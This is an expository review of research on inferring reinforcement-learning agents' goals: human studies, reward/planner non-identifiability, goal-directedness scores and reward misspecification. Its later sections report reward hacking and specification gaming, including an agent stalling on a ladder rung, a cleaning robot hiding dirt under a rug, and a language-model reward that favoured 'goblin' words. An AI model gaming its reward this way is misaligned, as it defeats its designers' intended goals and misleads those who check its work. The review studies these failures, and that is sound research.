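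### How experimenters decide which answer is right

Towers and colleagues counted an answer as right if it matched the agent's training reward. This doesn't establish whether the agent adopted the goal that its reward function describes. Researchers in earlier studies asked different questions and determined the right answers in different ways.

Septon and colleagues asked people to compare an agent's priorities in pairs. For example, does this driver care more about going fast or about staying in the right-most lane? People could also answer that the agent was indifferent, so guessing would be right a third of the time. (Towers and colleagues describe the task as choosing the better of two agents, but participants judged one agent at a time.)

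In the Highway driving experiment, the correct answers depended on the size of the rewards. The other two drivers, besides "Fast and Furious" and "Good Citizen", were "Dazed and Confused" and "Basic". "Dazed and Confused" earned 8 points for changing lanes, 5 for being in the right-most lane and 1 for speeding up. "Basic" earned 15 points for being in the right-most lane and nothing for changing lanes or speeding up. All four drivers lost 3 points for a crash, which also ended the episode.

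This approach failed in Pacman, so Septon and colleagues determined the correct answers there by observing the agents. They started from one set of rewards and multiplied each kind of reward by a weight that varied by agent. The table shows the resulting rewards next to the order of priorities that counted as correct.

| Agent | Dot | Energy pill | First blue ghost | Order of priorities counted as right |
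|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal Pill | 1 | 5 | 20 | Dots, energy pills, blue ghosts |
| Power Pill | 0.01 | 5 | 0.2 | Energy pills, then dots and blue ghosts equally |
| Blue Ghost | 0.1 | 0.5 | 200 | Blue ghosts, dots, energy pills |

For the Normal Pill agent, the right order is the reverse of the order of the rewards, because the maze contains so many dots. The Power Pill agent earned 20 times as much for a blue ghost as for a dot, but the experimenters judged it indifferent between the two.

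The question also doesn't distinguish between an agent's goal and what it needs to reach that goal. The Blue Ghost agent can't eat a ghost until it has eaten an energy pill, so it has to seek out energy pills to do well. Someone who noticed this and ranked energy pills above dots would have lost a mark.

Huber and colleagues had the same difficulty when they asked participants which objects mattered most to an agent's strategy. They derived the correct answer from the reward function, so for their ghost-hunting agent, participants got a point only if they chose blue ghosts, with or without Pacman, and got none if they also chose energy pills.

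Huber and colleagues' other question didn't require them to assume what each agent's goal was. For each pair of agents, they asked people which one they would want to play for them to score more points, and which to survive longer. They determined the correct answers by running each agent for 50 games. The ghost hunter averaged 2,036 points and survived for 708 steps, and the agent trained to eat energy pills averaged 1,488 points and 696 steps. The agent trained to avoid ghosts averaged 6,490 steps but only 944 points. Huber and colleagues dropped the question of whether the ghost hunter or the pill eater survives longer because the two survival times were so close. However, this method doesn't test whether people know an agent's goal.

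*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) used a matching task. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, summarised an agent's behaviour from written records of 50 episodes. Some participants read this summary, watched three videos of about 20 seconds each and chose the one that showed the same agent. Others did the same task with a video summary instead. The experimenters knew which agent each summary described, so there was no doubt about the right answer.

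The agents in this study didn't have different goals. One could see the whole area in front of it, one could see only a three-by-three area, and one moved at random. The first two were both trained to unlock a door in as few steps as possible. According to its summary, the short-sighted agent keeps going forward until it meets an obstacle and then turns right. This detail makes it much easier to pick out the right video, but it has nothing to do with the agent's goal. People could therefore score 100% on a matching task without learning anything about goals.

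| Study | Question | Basis for the right answer | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towers and colleagues | Which of four goals does the agent have? | Training reward | 25% |
| Septon and colleagues, Highway | Which of two things does the agent put first, if either? | Size of the rewards | 33% |
| Septon and colleagues, Pacman | Which of two things does the agent put first, if either? | Watching the agent and its estimates of return | 33% |
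| Huber and colleagues | Which one or two objects matter most? | Training reward | About 10% |
| Huber and colleagues | Which agent scores more, or survives longer? | Average results over 50 games | 50% |
| Admoni and colleagues | Which video shows the agent in the summary? | The agent that the summary describes | 33% |

Because the questions and the chance rates differ so much, a score of 50% in one study can't be compared directly with 50% in another.

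### What explanations added

Septon and colleagues tested an explanation called reward decomposition. Each agent's network has a separate part for each kind of reward, which estimates the future return from that reward. The agent chooses the action with the highest total estimate. A bar chart can show how much of an action's value comes from each kind of reward, such as speed or changing lanes.

The charts significantly improved people's answers in both environments, Highway (127 people) and Pacman (159 people). According to Huber and colleagues, people with these charts earned about 60% of the maximum score. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the charts may have suited the task too well, since the bars represented the same rewards that people were asked about. The Pacman result is also somewhat circular, because the experimenters used the agents' estimates of future return to determine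 the right answers, and the charts showed people those same estimates. The Highway result is better evidence because the right answers there were based on the rewards.

These charts, like the reward forecast in the study by Towers and colleagues, show something that behaviour doesn't. They also require the experimenter to build the agent in a special way and divide its reward into parts that people can understand.

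Huber and colleagues tried an explanation method that works on any trained agent. They trained a network to redraw a game screen with just enough changes to make the agent choose a different action. For example, if Pacman takes a long way round to a pill, but takes the short way when the screen is redrawn without a ghost, the ghost was probably the reason for the detour.

Three groups of people answered the question about important objects, which was worth up to 3 points, one for each agent. People who saw only the original screens and the agents' actions averaged 0.8. Those who also saw redrawn screens from an older method averaged 1.18, and those who saw screens from the new method averaged 1.65. The difference between 0.8 and 1.65 was statistically significant.

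It is unclear why the redrawn screens helped. Each one is meant to make the agent take a particular different action, but for the Pacman agents this worked only 46% to 59% of the time with the new method and 20% to 28% with the older one. Huber and colleagues expected the older method's mostly wrong pictures to mislead people, yet people who saw them scored higher than those who saw none. Seeing any picture in which some objects change may lead people to think harder about objects.

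The groups also differed in how many people were excluded. Each began with 30 people, and Huber and colleagues excluded anyone who never looked at the redrawn screens, wrote nonsense or finished far too quickly. This removed seven people from the group with the new method and none from the group without redrawn screens, where the first criterion could not apply. Some of the less careful participants may therefore have stayed in that group and lowered its average.

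None of the redrawn screens helped people choose the right agent for scoring points or surviving. Huber and colleagues suggest that making this choice also requires knowledge of the game. The ghost hunter scored more than twice as much as the agent that lived nine times as long, although people often assume that a Pacman that lives longer will score more points.

In the study by Admoni and colleagues, written summaries worked about as well as video summaries. Among 192 participants, both kinds led to better results than guessing for all three agents, and the differences between written and video summaries were not statistically significant. The written summaries, which a language model produced, were also fairly accurate, covering about 81% of the points that six researchers with experience of training agents made in their own descriptions after watching videos. They contained some errors,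 such as describing one agent as frequently checking for walls, which none of the experts who judged that point had seen.

Admoni and colleagues told the language model that the agent's task was to open the door, and the records included the reward the agent had collected so far. An experimenter using written summaries to test goal identification would have to remove both the task description and the reward, or the summaries could repeat the answer.

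People's opinions of the explanations were as unreliable in these studies as in the one by Towers and colleagues. Three quarters of Admoni and colleagues' participants preferred the written summary, though it didn't make them significantly more accurate. In Huber and colleagues' study, redrawing screens with the older method left participants less satisfied than showing no redrawn screens, and the new method didn't raise satisfaction. In Septon and colleagues' study, people shown bar charts answered better than those shown videos of important moments but were no more satisfied.

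### What people can tell from behaviour alone

Some of these studies included groups that saw only behaviour. Half of Septon and colleagues' participants watched short videos with no bar charts, eight for each Highway driver or five for each Pacman agent. Some saw moments chosen at random, while others saw moments picked by an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS because the choice of action made a big difference to the agent's expected return. The HIGHLIGHTS videos helped significantly in Pacman but not in Highway.

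People found it very hard to recognise small differences in priority. The "Fast and Furious" driver earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, but only 18% of people who saw random moments, and 26% of those who saw selected ones, recognised that speed was its top priority. Both figures are below the 33% expected from guessing, though with groups this small the second could easily be due to chance. Lane changes may be easier to notice in a video than changes of speed. When people also saw bar charts, the figures rose to 44% for random moments and 55% for selected ones.

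People also had trouble identifying the Blue Ghost agent's goal. Only 12% of those who watched random moments, and 30% of those who watched selected ones, realised that it prioritised ghosts over dots. Bar charts helped little, because the agent's predicted future return from dots was almost as high as from ghosts.

The comparison group in Huber and colleagues' study also saw only behaviour, as five screens per agent, each shown with the action the agent chose. The group averaged 0.8 points out of 3, or 27%, well above the roughly 10% expected from guessing. Five isolated moves therefore gave people some information about an agent's goal, but most people still got most agents wrong.

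These results don't show how well people could identify an agent's goal after watching a lot of its behaviour, because nobody in these studies watched an agent play whole games and then had to name its goal. The video clips in Towers and colleagues' study come closest, and they produced the highest accuracy in that study.

People may also not think in terms of goals unless someone asks them to. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) showed people examples of an agent's actions and asked them to predict what it would do in other situations. In one task, the agent moved around a grid of coloured squares and its rewards depended only on colour. When participants later explained how they had made their predictions, about 27% described something like inferring a reward, such as deciding that the agent always headed for a blue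 square. Another 15% had compared each situation with similar examples and copied the action. The other explanations were too vague to classify.

The 20 people who had inferred a reward predicted 66% of the actions correctly, compared with 27% for the 11 who had copied similar examples and 20% for guessing. These groups are small, and people who can describe their method clearly may also be more careful. Still, the difference is large and plausible, because knowing which colour the agent prefers helps predict its actions anywhere on the grid.

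In Lage and colleagues' other task, the agent chose treatments for a simulated HIV patient based on six measurements. Most people (78%) copied similar examples, and only one described what the agent might be trying to achieve. Lage and colleagues suggest that people resort to copying when they don't know the subject well. Participants in a goal identification test get a list of goals, so the test can't show how many would have looked for a goal without the list.

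## What if the agent plans badly or has no goal?

An observer who sees agent A walk to the apple will probably assume that A is good at getting reward and conclude that its reward function favours apples. If A instead always chose the action with the lowest expected return, the same walk would mean that A loses points for reaching apples.

Behaviour therefore depends on both a reward function and a way of turning it into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the second part a planner. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy, p(R) = π. The observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R. At least three pairs produce A's behaviour in the corridor:

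| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Chooses the best action | 1 for the apple, 0 for the pear |
| Chooses the worst action | −1 for the apple, 0 for the pear |
| Walks to the apple whatever the reward function | 0 everywhere |

The trick in the second row works for any agent. Armstrong and Mindermann define the opposite of a planner, −p, as the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Then −p(−R) = p(R), so reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the policy unchanged. The two reversals cancel in every environment, so watching the agent in more environments can't distinguish the original pair from the reversed one, though it can narrow down the reward function of an optimal agent.

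A planner that ignores the reward function, as in the third row, is compatible with every reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any of them. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a program meant to act on the agent's behalf does, some reward function that fits the agent's behaviour makes the program's regret at least half as large as the worst possible.

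### Why simplicity doesn't choose the right pair

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, though usually sensible, fails when we infer the goals of an agent that may plan badly. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object.

Adding one line that applies the planner to the reward function turns a program for any compatible pair into a program for the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. The pair with zero reward is hardly more complicated than the policy, since it needs only the policy and an instruction to ignore the reward function, so it must be close to the simplest pair possible. The same is true of a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, combined with a reward function that gives 1 for the action the policy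 chooses. The pair with reward R and the opposite pair with −R differ by only two minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to choose between them either.

The result depends somewhat on the programming language, because one could invent a language with the answer built in, where the true pair is a single symbol. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, nor does limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function. The pair with zero reward already has the simplest possible reward function.

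Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that, for people, simplicity favours the wrong pairs. They argue that a realistic description of a person's planning would have to include all their biases. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Describing such details would take a lot of information that the policy doesn't supply, such as which choices count as mistakes.

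This argument is less convincing for trained agents. The shortest description of a Pacman agent's policy may well be "run this learning algorithm on this reward function with this random seed", which also describes the true pair. Simplicity then doesn't count against the true pair, but the true pair can at best tie with the three useless pairs.

### What modest assumptions can do

Weak assumptions are enough to exclude the extreme pairs of planner and reward function. If the agent does better than chance at its own goal, it isn't choosing the worst actions. If a different reward function would have changed its behaviour, its planner uses the reward function. If rewards depend only on where the agent ends up, the reward function can't just give it 1 for whichever actions it takes.

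Armstrong and Mindermann accept this reply and say that their result is "no reason for despair". They call such assumptions normative because the assumptions concern what counts as acting sensibly. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must share such assumptions. Their argument shows only that an observer can't infer these assumptions from the agent's behaviour.

The modest assumptions may not rule out subtler mistakes about planning. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. Alice plans well in both cases, but her goals are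 exact opposites. An observer would need to know how she estimates Bob's hand, or see her play when she knows what he holds, to tell which goal she has.

### How much a small error about the planner matters

Observers usually have to work with a planner that is only roughly right. Skalse points out that a complete account of how people's preferences produce their behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) examined whether a nearly correct planner leads to a nearly correct reward function, and found that it depends on which part of the planner is wrong.

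An error in β, the rationality parameter, is harmless if the observer can choose any reward function. An observer who thought the agent was twice as rational as it is would infer a reward of 0.5 for an apple instead of 1, which expresses the same goal. In the earlier maze example, the observer had to choose from a list of reward functions that didn't include this one, so doubling β made "either" look more likely than "apples".

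An error in the discount rate can do much more damage. Skalse and Abate describe an agent that can go straight to its destination or pass through another state on the way. Suppose the direct route is worth 1, the detour is worth nothing and the agent's discount rate is 0.9, so it goes directly. An observer who thinks the rate is 0.89 could explain this with a reward function that gives 1 for the direct route, −178 for the first step of the detour and 200 for the second. At a rate of 0.89, the detour is worth −178 + 0.89 × 200 = 0, so going directly is best. But at the agent's real rate of 0.9, the detour is worth −178 + 0.9 × 200 = 2, so an agent with this reward function would have taken it.

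A smaller error in γ requires larger rewards to produce the same effect. But Skalse and Abate proved that any error in γ, however small, can leave the observer with a reward function about as far from the true one, as measured by a STARC distance, as an unrelated function would be.

The same is true of any error about the rules of the environment. Suppose an agent on a slippery grid tries to move right and is equally likely to land directly to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward function gives 1 for each outcome. Another gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal outcome. Both average 1, so they produce the same behaviour. An observer who wrongly believes the grid isn't slippery would think the first function rewards moving right and the second penalises it.

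Small errors in the observed policy can also lead an observer to infer the opposite goal. In the maze with β = 1.39, an agent that gets 0.01 for an apple and nothing for a pear turns towards the apple 50.35% of the time, and one that loses 0.01 for an apple does so 49.65% of the time. An observer would need to see tens of thousands of forks to tell the two agents apart. Ruling out small rewards doesn't solve this, because adding potential shaping to both functions can make the rewards large without changing how either agent behaves.

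These are worst cases, and some are contrived, such as using −178 and 200 to explain why an agent took the direct route. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of the problems, as long as the true one is still included. A list of candidates restricts them severely, and in a goal identification test the experimenter can guarantee that the true reward function is on the list.

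### Why the test hides the problem

A goal identification test also removes most of the uncertainty about the planner. Towers and colleagues trained their four Pacman agents the same way but with different reward functions, so any systematic difference between the agents' strategies had to come from the reward functions.

Two of the reward functions, "survive" and "lose a life", were exact opposites. A Pacman that keeps away from ghosts could therefore be a good planner trained to survive, or one trained to lose a life that plans as badly as possible. We reject the second explanation because we know that training makes agents better at getting reward. But this relies on knowing how the experimenter made the agents, and an observer who met an unfamiliar agent outside the experiment might not know how it was made.

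A high score in the test therefore shows that an observer can infer the reward function when the planner is known, but not that the observer could infer both the reward function and the planner. To make the test harder, an experimenter could train agents on each reward function with several algorithms, discount rates and lengths of training, without telling the observer which agent had which. Even an observer choosing from a list can then identify an agent wrongly. If γ is 0.9 but the observer thinks it is 0.99, the observer would expect agent C to take the pear from everywhere in the corridor, and would identify it as A on seeing it take the apple from two steps away.

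The experimenter knows both the agents' reward functions and the resulting policies, so a program could also learn from these examples how planners turn reward functions into policies. Such examples are hard to get for people because we don't know their reward functions.

### A score for "none of the candidates"

Some agents may not be pursuing any of the listed goals, or any goal at all. Bayes' rule can't reveal this on its own, because the probabilities of the candidate goals always add up to 1. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score that can detect it. The score is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing a goal to something when doing so helps us predict what it does.

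Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares two predictions of an agent's actions. One assumes that the agent is pursuing a goal U with some degree of skill, and the other assumes that it acts at random. If the agent has k possible actions at each step, its score for U is

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[ Σ_t ( log π_β(a_t|s_t) − log(1/k) ) ]

π_β is a Boltzmann-rational policy for U that accounts for the randomness of its later actions. It is the most random policy that achieves a given level of success at U, so using it requires no assumptions about the agent beyond its goal and skill. E_π is the average over the agent's behaviour. The formula uses whichever β best predicts that behaviour, so an agent can score above zero without being optimal.

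MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of a small grid. Cheese is equally likely to be on its left or right, and the mouse moves once. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the predicted probabilities is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or about −0.50 with natural logarithms. Random guessing would give log 0.5, or about −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, so it scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69.

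| Chance that the mouse goes to the cheese | Score for "get the cheese" |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

In a goal identification test, an experimenter could calculate this score for every candidate. If all the scores were close to zero, the right answer would be "none of these". To choose the cutoff, the experimenter could include some untrained agents and some trained on reward functions that aren't on the list. Scores add up over decisions, so it would be best to divide them by the number of decisions before comparing agents that last for different lengths of time.

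In the lower half of the table, a mouse that avoids the cheese scores as high as one that seeks it, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the score measures how unlikely the mouse's results are to be accidental, and a mouse that consistently misses the cheese isn't doing so by accident. But every Pacman agent would then get equal scores for "survive" and "lose a life". MacDermott and colleagues mention a simple correction, which is to make the score negative when the agent does worse than random at the goal. An observer who has to name the goal needs this correction, which means assuming that agents don't act against their own goals.

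A score of zero can also have more than one cause. In the maze of apples and pears, an agent trained on "either" gets the same reward whichever way it turns, so it scores zero for its own training reward, as an untrained agent would. MacDermott and colleagues proved that the score is zero whenever an agent's actions can't affect the goal. They therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that there is none. An agent may also score low because it lacks the ability to reach its goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise this problem about behavioural measures in general in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*.

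### When another goal fits better

The score also works without a list, because a program can search a large set of possible goals, such as all those a small neural network can express, for the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent gets a reward of 10 in the goal square, -10 in a cliff square and -1 anywhere else. Wind sometimes blows it towards the cliff. Both scores fell as they made an optimal agent act randomly more often.

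They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and otherwise changed only the policy, using the optimal one for each size. The score for the true reward function fell because more policies do well when the goal is easy to reach, which makes success weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The score from the search stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true reward function did. An observer without a list of candidate goals could reasonably name the narrower goal, but this answer would count as wrong because it differs from the true reward function.

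However, the search has to exclude some goals. If a goal can refer to the agent's own actions, every agent that never acts randomly gets the maximum score, because its goal could be to do what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining goals over states of the environment. The choice of states still matters, since an agent may be pursuing something that nobody thought to measure. The method also requires running other policies in the environment, so recordings of the agent are not enough.

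### Telling trained policies from random ones

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, took a different approach, asking whether a policy looks like the product of any reward function at all. They produced one set of policies by choosing an action at random for every state. They produced another by writing random reward functions and finding the best policy for each. A policy's goal-directedness is then

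G(π) = P(π | best for a random reward function) / P(π | random actions)

These probabilities are hard to calculate directly, so Xu and Rivera trained a classifier, a program that estimates the probability c that a policy came from the second set. If both sets are the same size, G = c/(1 − c), so a policy scores 4 if the classifier gives it an 80% chance of having come from a reward function.

Simple features of a policy helped the classifier in 10,000 small environments, each with ten states and four actions, one of which always let the agent stay where it was. The most useful feature was how often the policy stayed put forever. Policies made for a reward function did this less often and tended to pass through states with more ways out, presumably because the agent was travelling to somewhere valuable. But when Xu and Rivera made the results of actions random, 10,000 reward functions produced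 almost as many different best policies, spread about as evenly as random policies, and the two kinds were harder to tell apart. Their features also weren't good enough to distinguish policies for reward functions with only a few rewards from policies for functions with rewards everywhere.

The method did worse in Taxi, a standard game in which a taxi collects a passenger and drives them to a destination. The classifiers learned to separate policies trained on few rewards from those trained on many. Xu and Rivera then took policies trained to play the game and changed 70 to 80 of their actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. In a second test, they swapped actions in pairs, north with south and east with west. The ratings stayed about the same in both tests, which suggests that the classifiers had learned a pattern unrelated to whether the taxi was making progress. Xu and Rivera call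 their Taxi results inconclusive and note that it is hard to find policies whose goal-directedness everyone agrees on.

### Can anyone measure whether an agent has a goal?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think these difficulties can't be overcome, because "goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively". In their view, a score such as MEG describes how well a particular model fits a system, and a different model could give a different score.

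Some of their examples are less damaging. They imagine one mouse in a grid with no cheese and another in a grid where every path ends in the same black hole. In both grids, wandering at random pursues the goal as well as any other behaviour. MEG scores these mice zero, as it does the agent trained on "either", and zero is sensible when the situation provides no evidence.

Rajcic and Søgaard make a stronger point about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, cheese right now, or to stop being hungry. Each description can be made more specific without end, and the mouse's behaviour will often fit many of them equally well. A list of candidates avoids this problem only because the experimenter has already decided how specific the answer should be. They also consider two mice after the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on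 what the other will do, so the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside the agent would reveal its goal. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, but the experiment supports only the weaker conclusion that these classifiers couldn't read the task from the raw weights. Many different sets of weights can perform the same task, and running the networks on a few examples would probably have revealed which task each had learned.

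Someone who treats goals as tools for prediction can accept much of the objection. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, proved that any system can be described as acting on a goal and beliefs, although the description may be trivial, such as a goal that the system will reach whatever it does. Usually several descriptions fit. McGregor and colleagues regard this as a strength of their theory because it lets the observer choose the most useful description. Rajcic and Søgaard say they are "amenable" to using goals as heuristics, as long as researchers state their assumptions and keep to settings where these are appropriate.

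On this view, measurements of goals are relative but not arbitrary, because two researchers who agree on the environment, the variables and the candidate goals will calculate the same MEG score for the same policy. The objection also doesn't affect the answer key of a goal identification test, because the experimenter has a record of which reward function was used. It does affect the further claim that this reward function describes the agent's goal. Someone who values goals for their predictions would check that claim by putting the agent in new situations. MacDermott and colleagues likewise suggest that a true goal should keep predicting an agent's behaviour when its circumstances change, while a spurious one may fit only the situations where the observer first saw the agent.

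## Does a reward function express the goal its designer had in mind?

In a goal identification test, the observer usually chooses among plain-language descriptions of the reward functions. If a description fits its reward function badly, an observer can correctly work out what an agent is doing and still choose the wrong description.

### What "survive" rewards

Towers and colleagues used the label "survive" for a reward of half a point per timestep alive. They expected this reward to produce defensive play, with Pacman avoiding ghosts and saving energy pills for protection. Many people who read the label would probably imagine Pacman clearing the maze as usual but taking few risks.

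The reward function gives nothing for clearing the maze, though. Suppose γ is 0.99 and Pacman finds a corner where the ghosts never catch her. Staying there forever earns 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50, the most that any policy can earn. If she eats the last dot and lasts another 200 steps on a harder level, she earns 50 × (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰), or about 43. The best policy is therefore to leave the last dot alone. If the maze has no safe corner, the best policy depends on details of the game. For example, a new level puts the ghosts back where they started, so finishing a level might be a good way to escape them.

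Agents can stall to keep collecting reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a 2018 study in which an agent played the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward function. The agent had to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level, and it earned reward for reaching the top rung. Completing the level would have ended the game and the reward, so the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In *Learning to Locomote* (2020), a simulated walker earned a constant bonus for not falling over. A bonus of 1 worked well, but with a bonus of 5 the learning algorithm exploited the bonus and neglected the other rewards.

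The label "lose a life" depends on the environment as well as the reward function. Getting caught is the quickest way for Pacman to end the episode, but in a maze with an exit and no ghosts, losing half a point per step would teach an agent to leave quickly. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports that agents learned to complete some simple tasks from a constant negative reward, because completing the task ended the episode.

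"Eat energy pills and ghosts" is also incomplete because it leaves out the dots. Each maze has only four energy pills, and once Pacman has eaten them, it must clear the remaining dots and reach the next level to get more. An agent that looks far enough ahead would therefore spend much of its time eating dots, even though they earn no direct reward.

### A cleaning robot that hid the dirt

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a reward function as misspecified when it ranks outcomes differently from the true objective. "Survive" is misspecified if its designer wanted careful ordinary play, because the agent earns more by stalling next to the last dot than by clearing the level. If the designer only wanted Pacman to stay alive, the reward function matches the goal, and a reader who expected ordinary play has misunderstood the label.

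Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a small environment where the two rankings clearly differ. A robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty, and one a disposal bin. It can pick up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. The intended goal is to get dirt into the bin, but the reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty:

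- Sensor reward = number of cells that are empty or covered
- True reward = 1 for each unit of dirt delivered to the bin

Before training anything, Osei compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One covered every patch of dirt and had an average final sensor reading of 24.0, with no deliveries. The other carried dirt to the bin and averaged 23.9, with 3.6 deliveries. The readings were nearly the same, and covering dirt is quicker.

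Osei then trained a deep Q-network for 500 episodes, using changes in the sensor count as the reward and potential shaping to help it find the dirt. The agent raised the count from 20 to 23, covered two patches and delivered nothing. To gain 3, it must have dealt with a third patch as well, perhaps by picking it up and never delivering it. However, Osei's accounting lists a gain of only 2, so one of the figures seems to be wrong. A second agent lost 2 points whenever it covered dirt or ended an episode still carrying some, and it also learned from recordings of honest cleaning. It reached 23 too, but covered nothing and delivered two units.

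If a goal identification test labelled the first agent "clean the floor", an observer who saw it covering dirt would reasonably choose "hide the dirt" if that were an option. That answer would count as wrong, even though it is a better description than the label of what the reward function encouraged.

A reward can also fail to express its designer's goal outside small experiments. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increasing mentions of goblins and gremlins by the company's language models to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, this reward tended to score answers with those words higher than answers to the same problem without them. Nobody had intended to reward these words, and the reward's name did not suggest that it would.

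### Why designers write the wrong reward function

Even in simple environments, experts write reward functions that don't express the goal they had in mind. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 reinforcement learning practitioners to train an agent in a four-by-four grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's task was to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and it became thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. Each practitioner wrote a reward function by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. For 53% of them, the best policy under their reward function differed from the best policy for the task.

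Booth and colleagues found that the experts tended to rate how good each situation was, while the agent adds the ratings up. Suppose a designer gives 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of them and −1 for being both. Each rating is sensible, but together they can favor an agent that never eats. If the food and water are six steps apart, an agent that walks back and forth between them averages less than 0.2 per step, because it spends so long walking while both hungry and thirsty. An agent that stands at the water and keeps drinking averages at least 0.35.

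Describing the goal in more detail doesn't necessarily produce a better reward function. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, had a language model, Gemini 3, write reward functions for setting pandemic rules, giving insulin and driving on a highway. When they gave it an extremely detailed description of the true reward function, the one it wrote was often no closer to the true one than when they gave it no description. They got better results by having the model propose things to measure, such as the number of critically ill people, and then asking for preferences between imagined outcomes to set the weights.

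### Treating the reward function as evidence

A reward function can still reveal a lot about what its designer wanted, if we consider which situations the designer had in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward function that favours short routes and discourages driving on grass. She doesn't think of lava, so the reward function doesn't penalise driving through it when the robot later meets some.

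Inverse reward design infers the intended goal from three things: the reward function Alice wrote, the environment she had in mind and a prior over the goals she might have. Its main assumption is that designers tend to write reward functions that lead to good behaviour, by their own standards, in the environment they have in mind. If w̃ stands for the weights Alice wrote, w* for the weights she intended and M̃ for that environment, the likelihood is

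P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β E[w* · φ(ξ)])

Here ξ is a path that a robot trained on w̃ might take through M̃, and φ(ξ) counts what the path contains, such as grass cells. The product w* · φ(ξ) is therefore the path's value by Alice's real standards, and E averages it over the robot's likely paths. The number β measures how good Alice is at designing reward functions. Bayes' rule then gives

P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w*, M̃) × P(w*)

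Suppose Alice's map has two routes to the target, one across six cells of dirt and the other across two cells of dirt and two of grass. Every cell subtracts 1 point, and each grass cell subtracts 2 more if Alice minds grass. The dirt route is then worth −6 to her either way, while the grass route is worth −8 if she minds grass and −4 if she doesn't. For simplicity, suppose she can write only two reward functions, one for each route, and that β is 1. The probability that she writes the one for the dirt route is e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸), or 0.88, if she minds grass, and 0.12 if she doesn't. With equal priors, a robot that receives the reward function for the dirt route should assign a probability of 0.88 to her minding grass.

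Now suppose the robot also considers whether Alice dislikes lava, likes it or doesn't care. Neither route contains any, so the likelihood is the same in all three cases and the robot's beliefs about lava stay at their prior. The robot shouldn't conclude that lava is harmless just because the reward function doesn't mention it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this reasoning to the way people understand "some of the apples are red" by considering what else the speaker could have said.

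Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot act on this uncertainty by drawing several sets of weights from the posterior and planning for the worst of them, which made it drive around the lava. They also tested a case in which two sensors gave matching readings for every cell in the designer's environment but later gave conflicting readings for lava, which one identified as the target and the other as grass. The robot went to a cell that both sensors identified as the target. Robots that took the written reward function literally entered lava more often.

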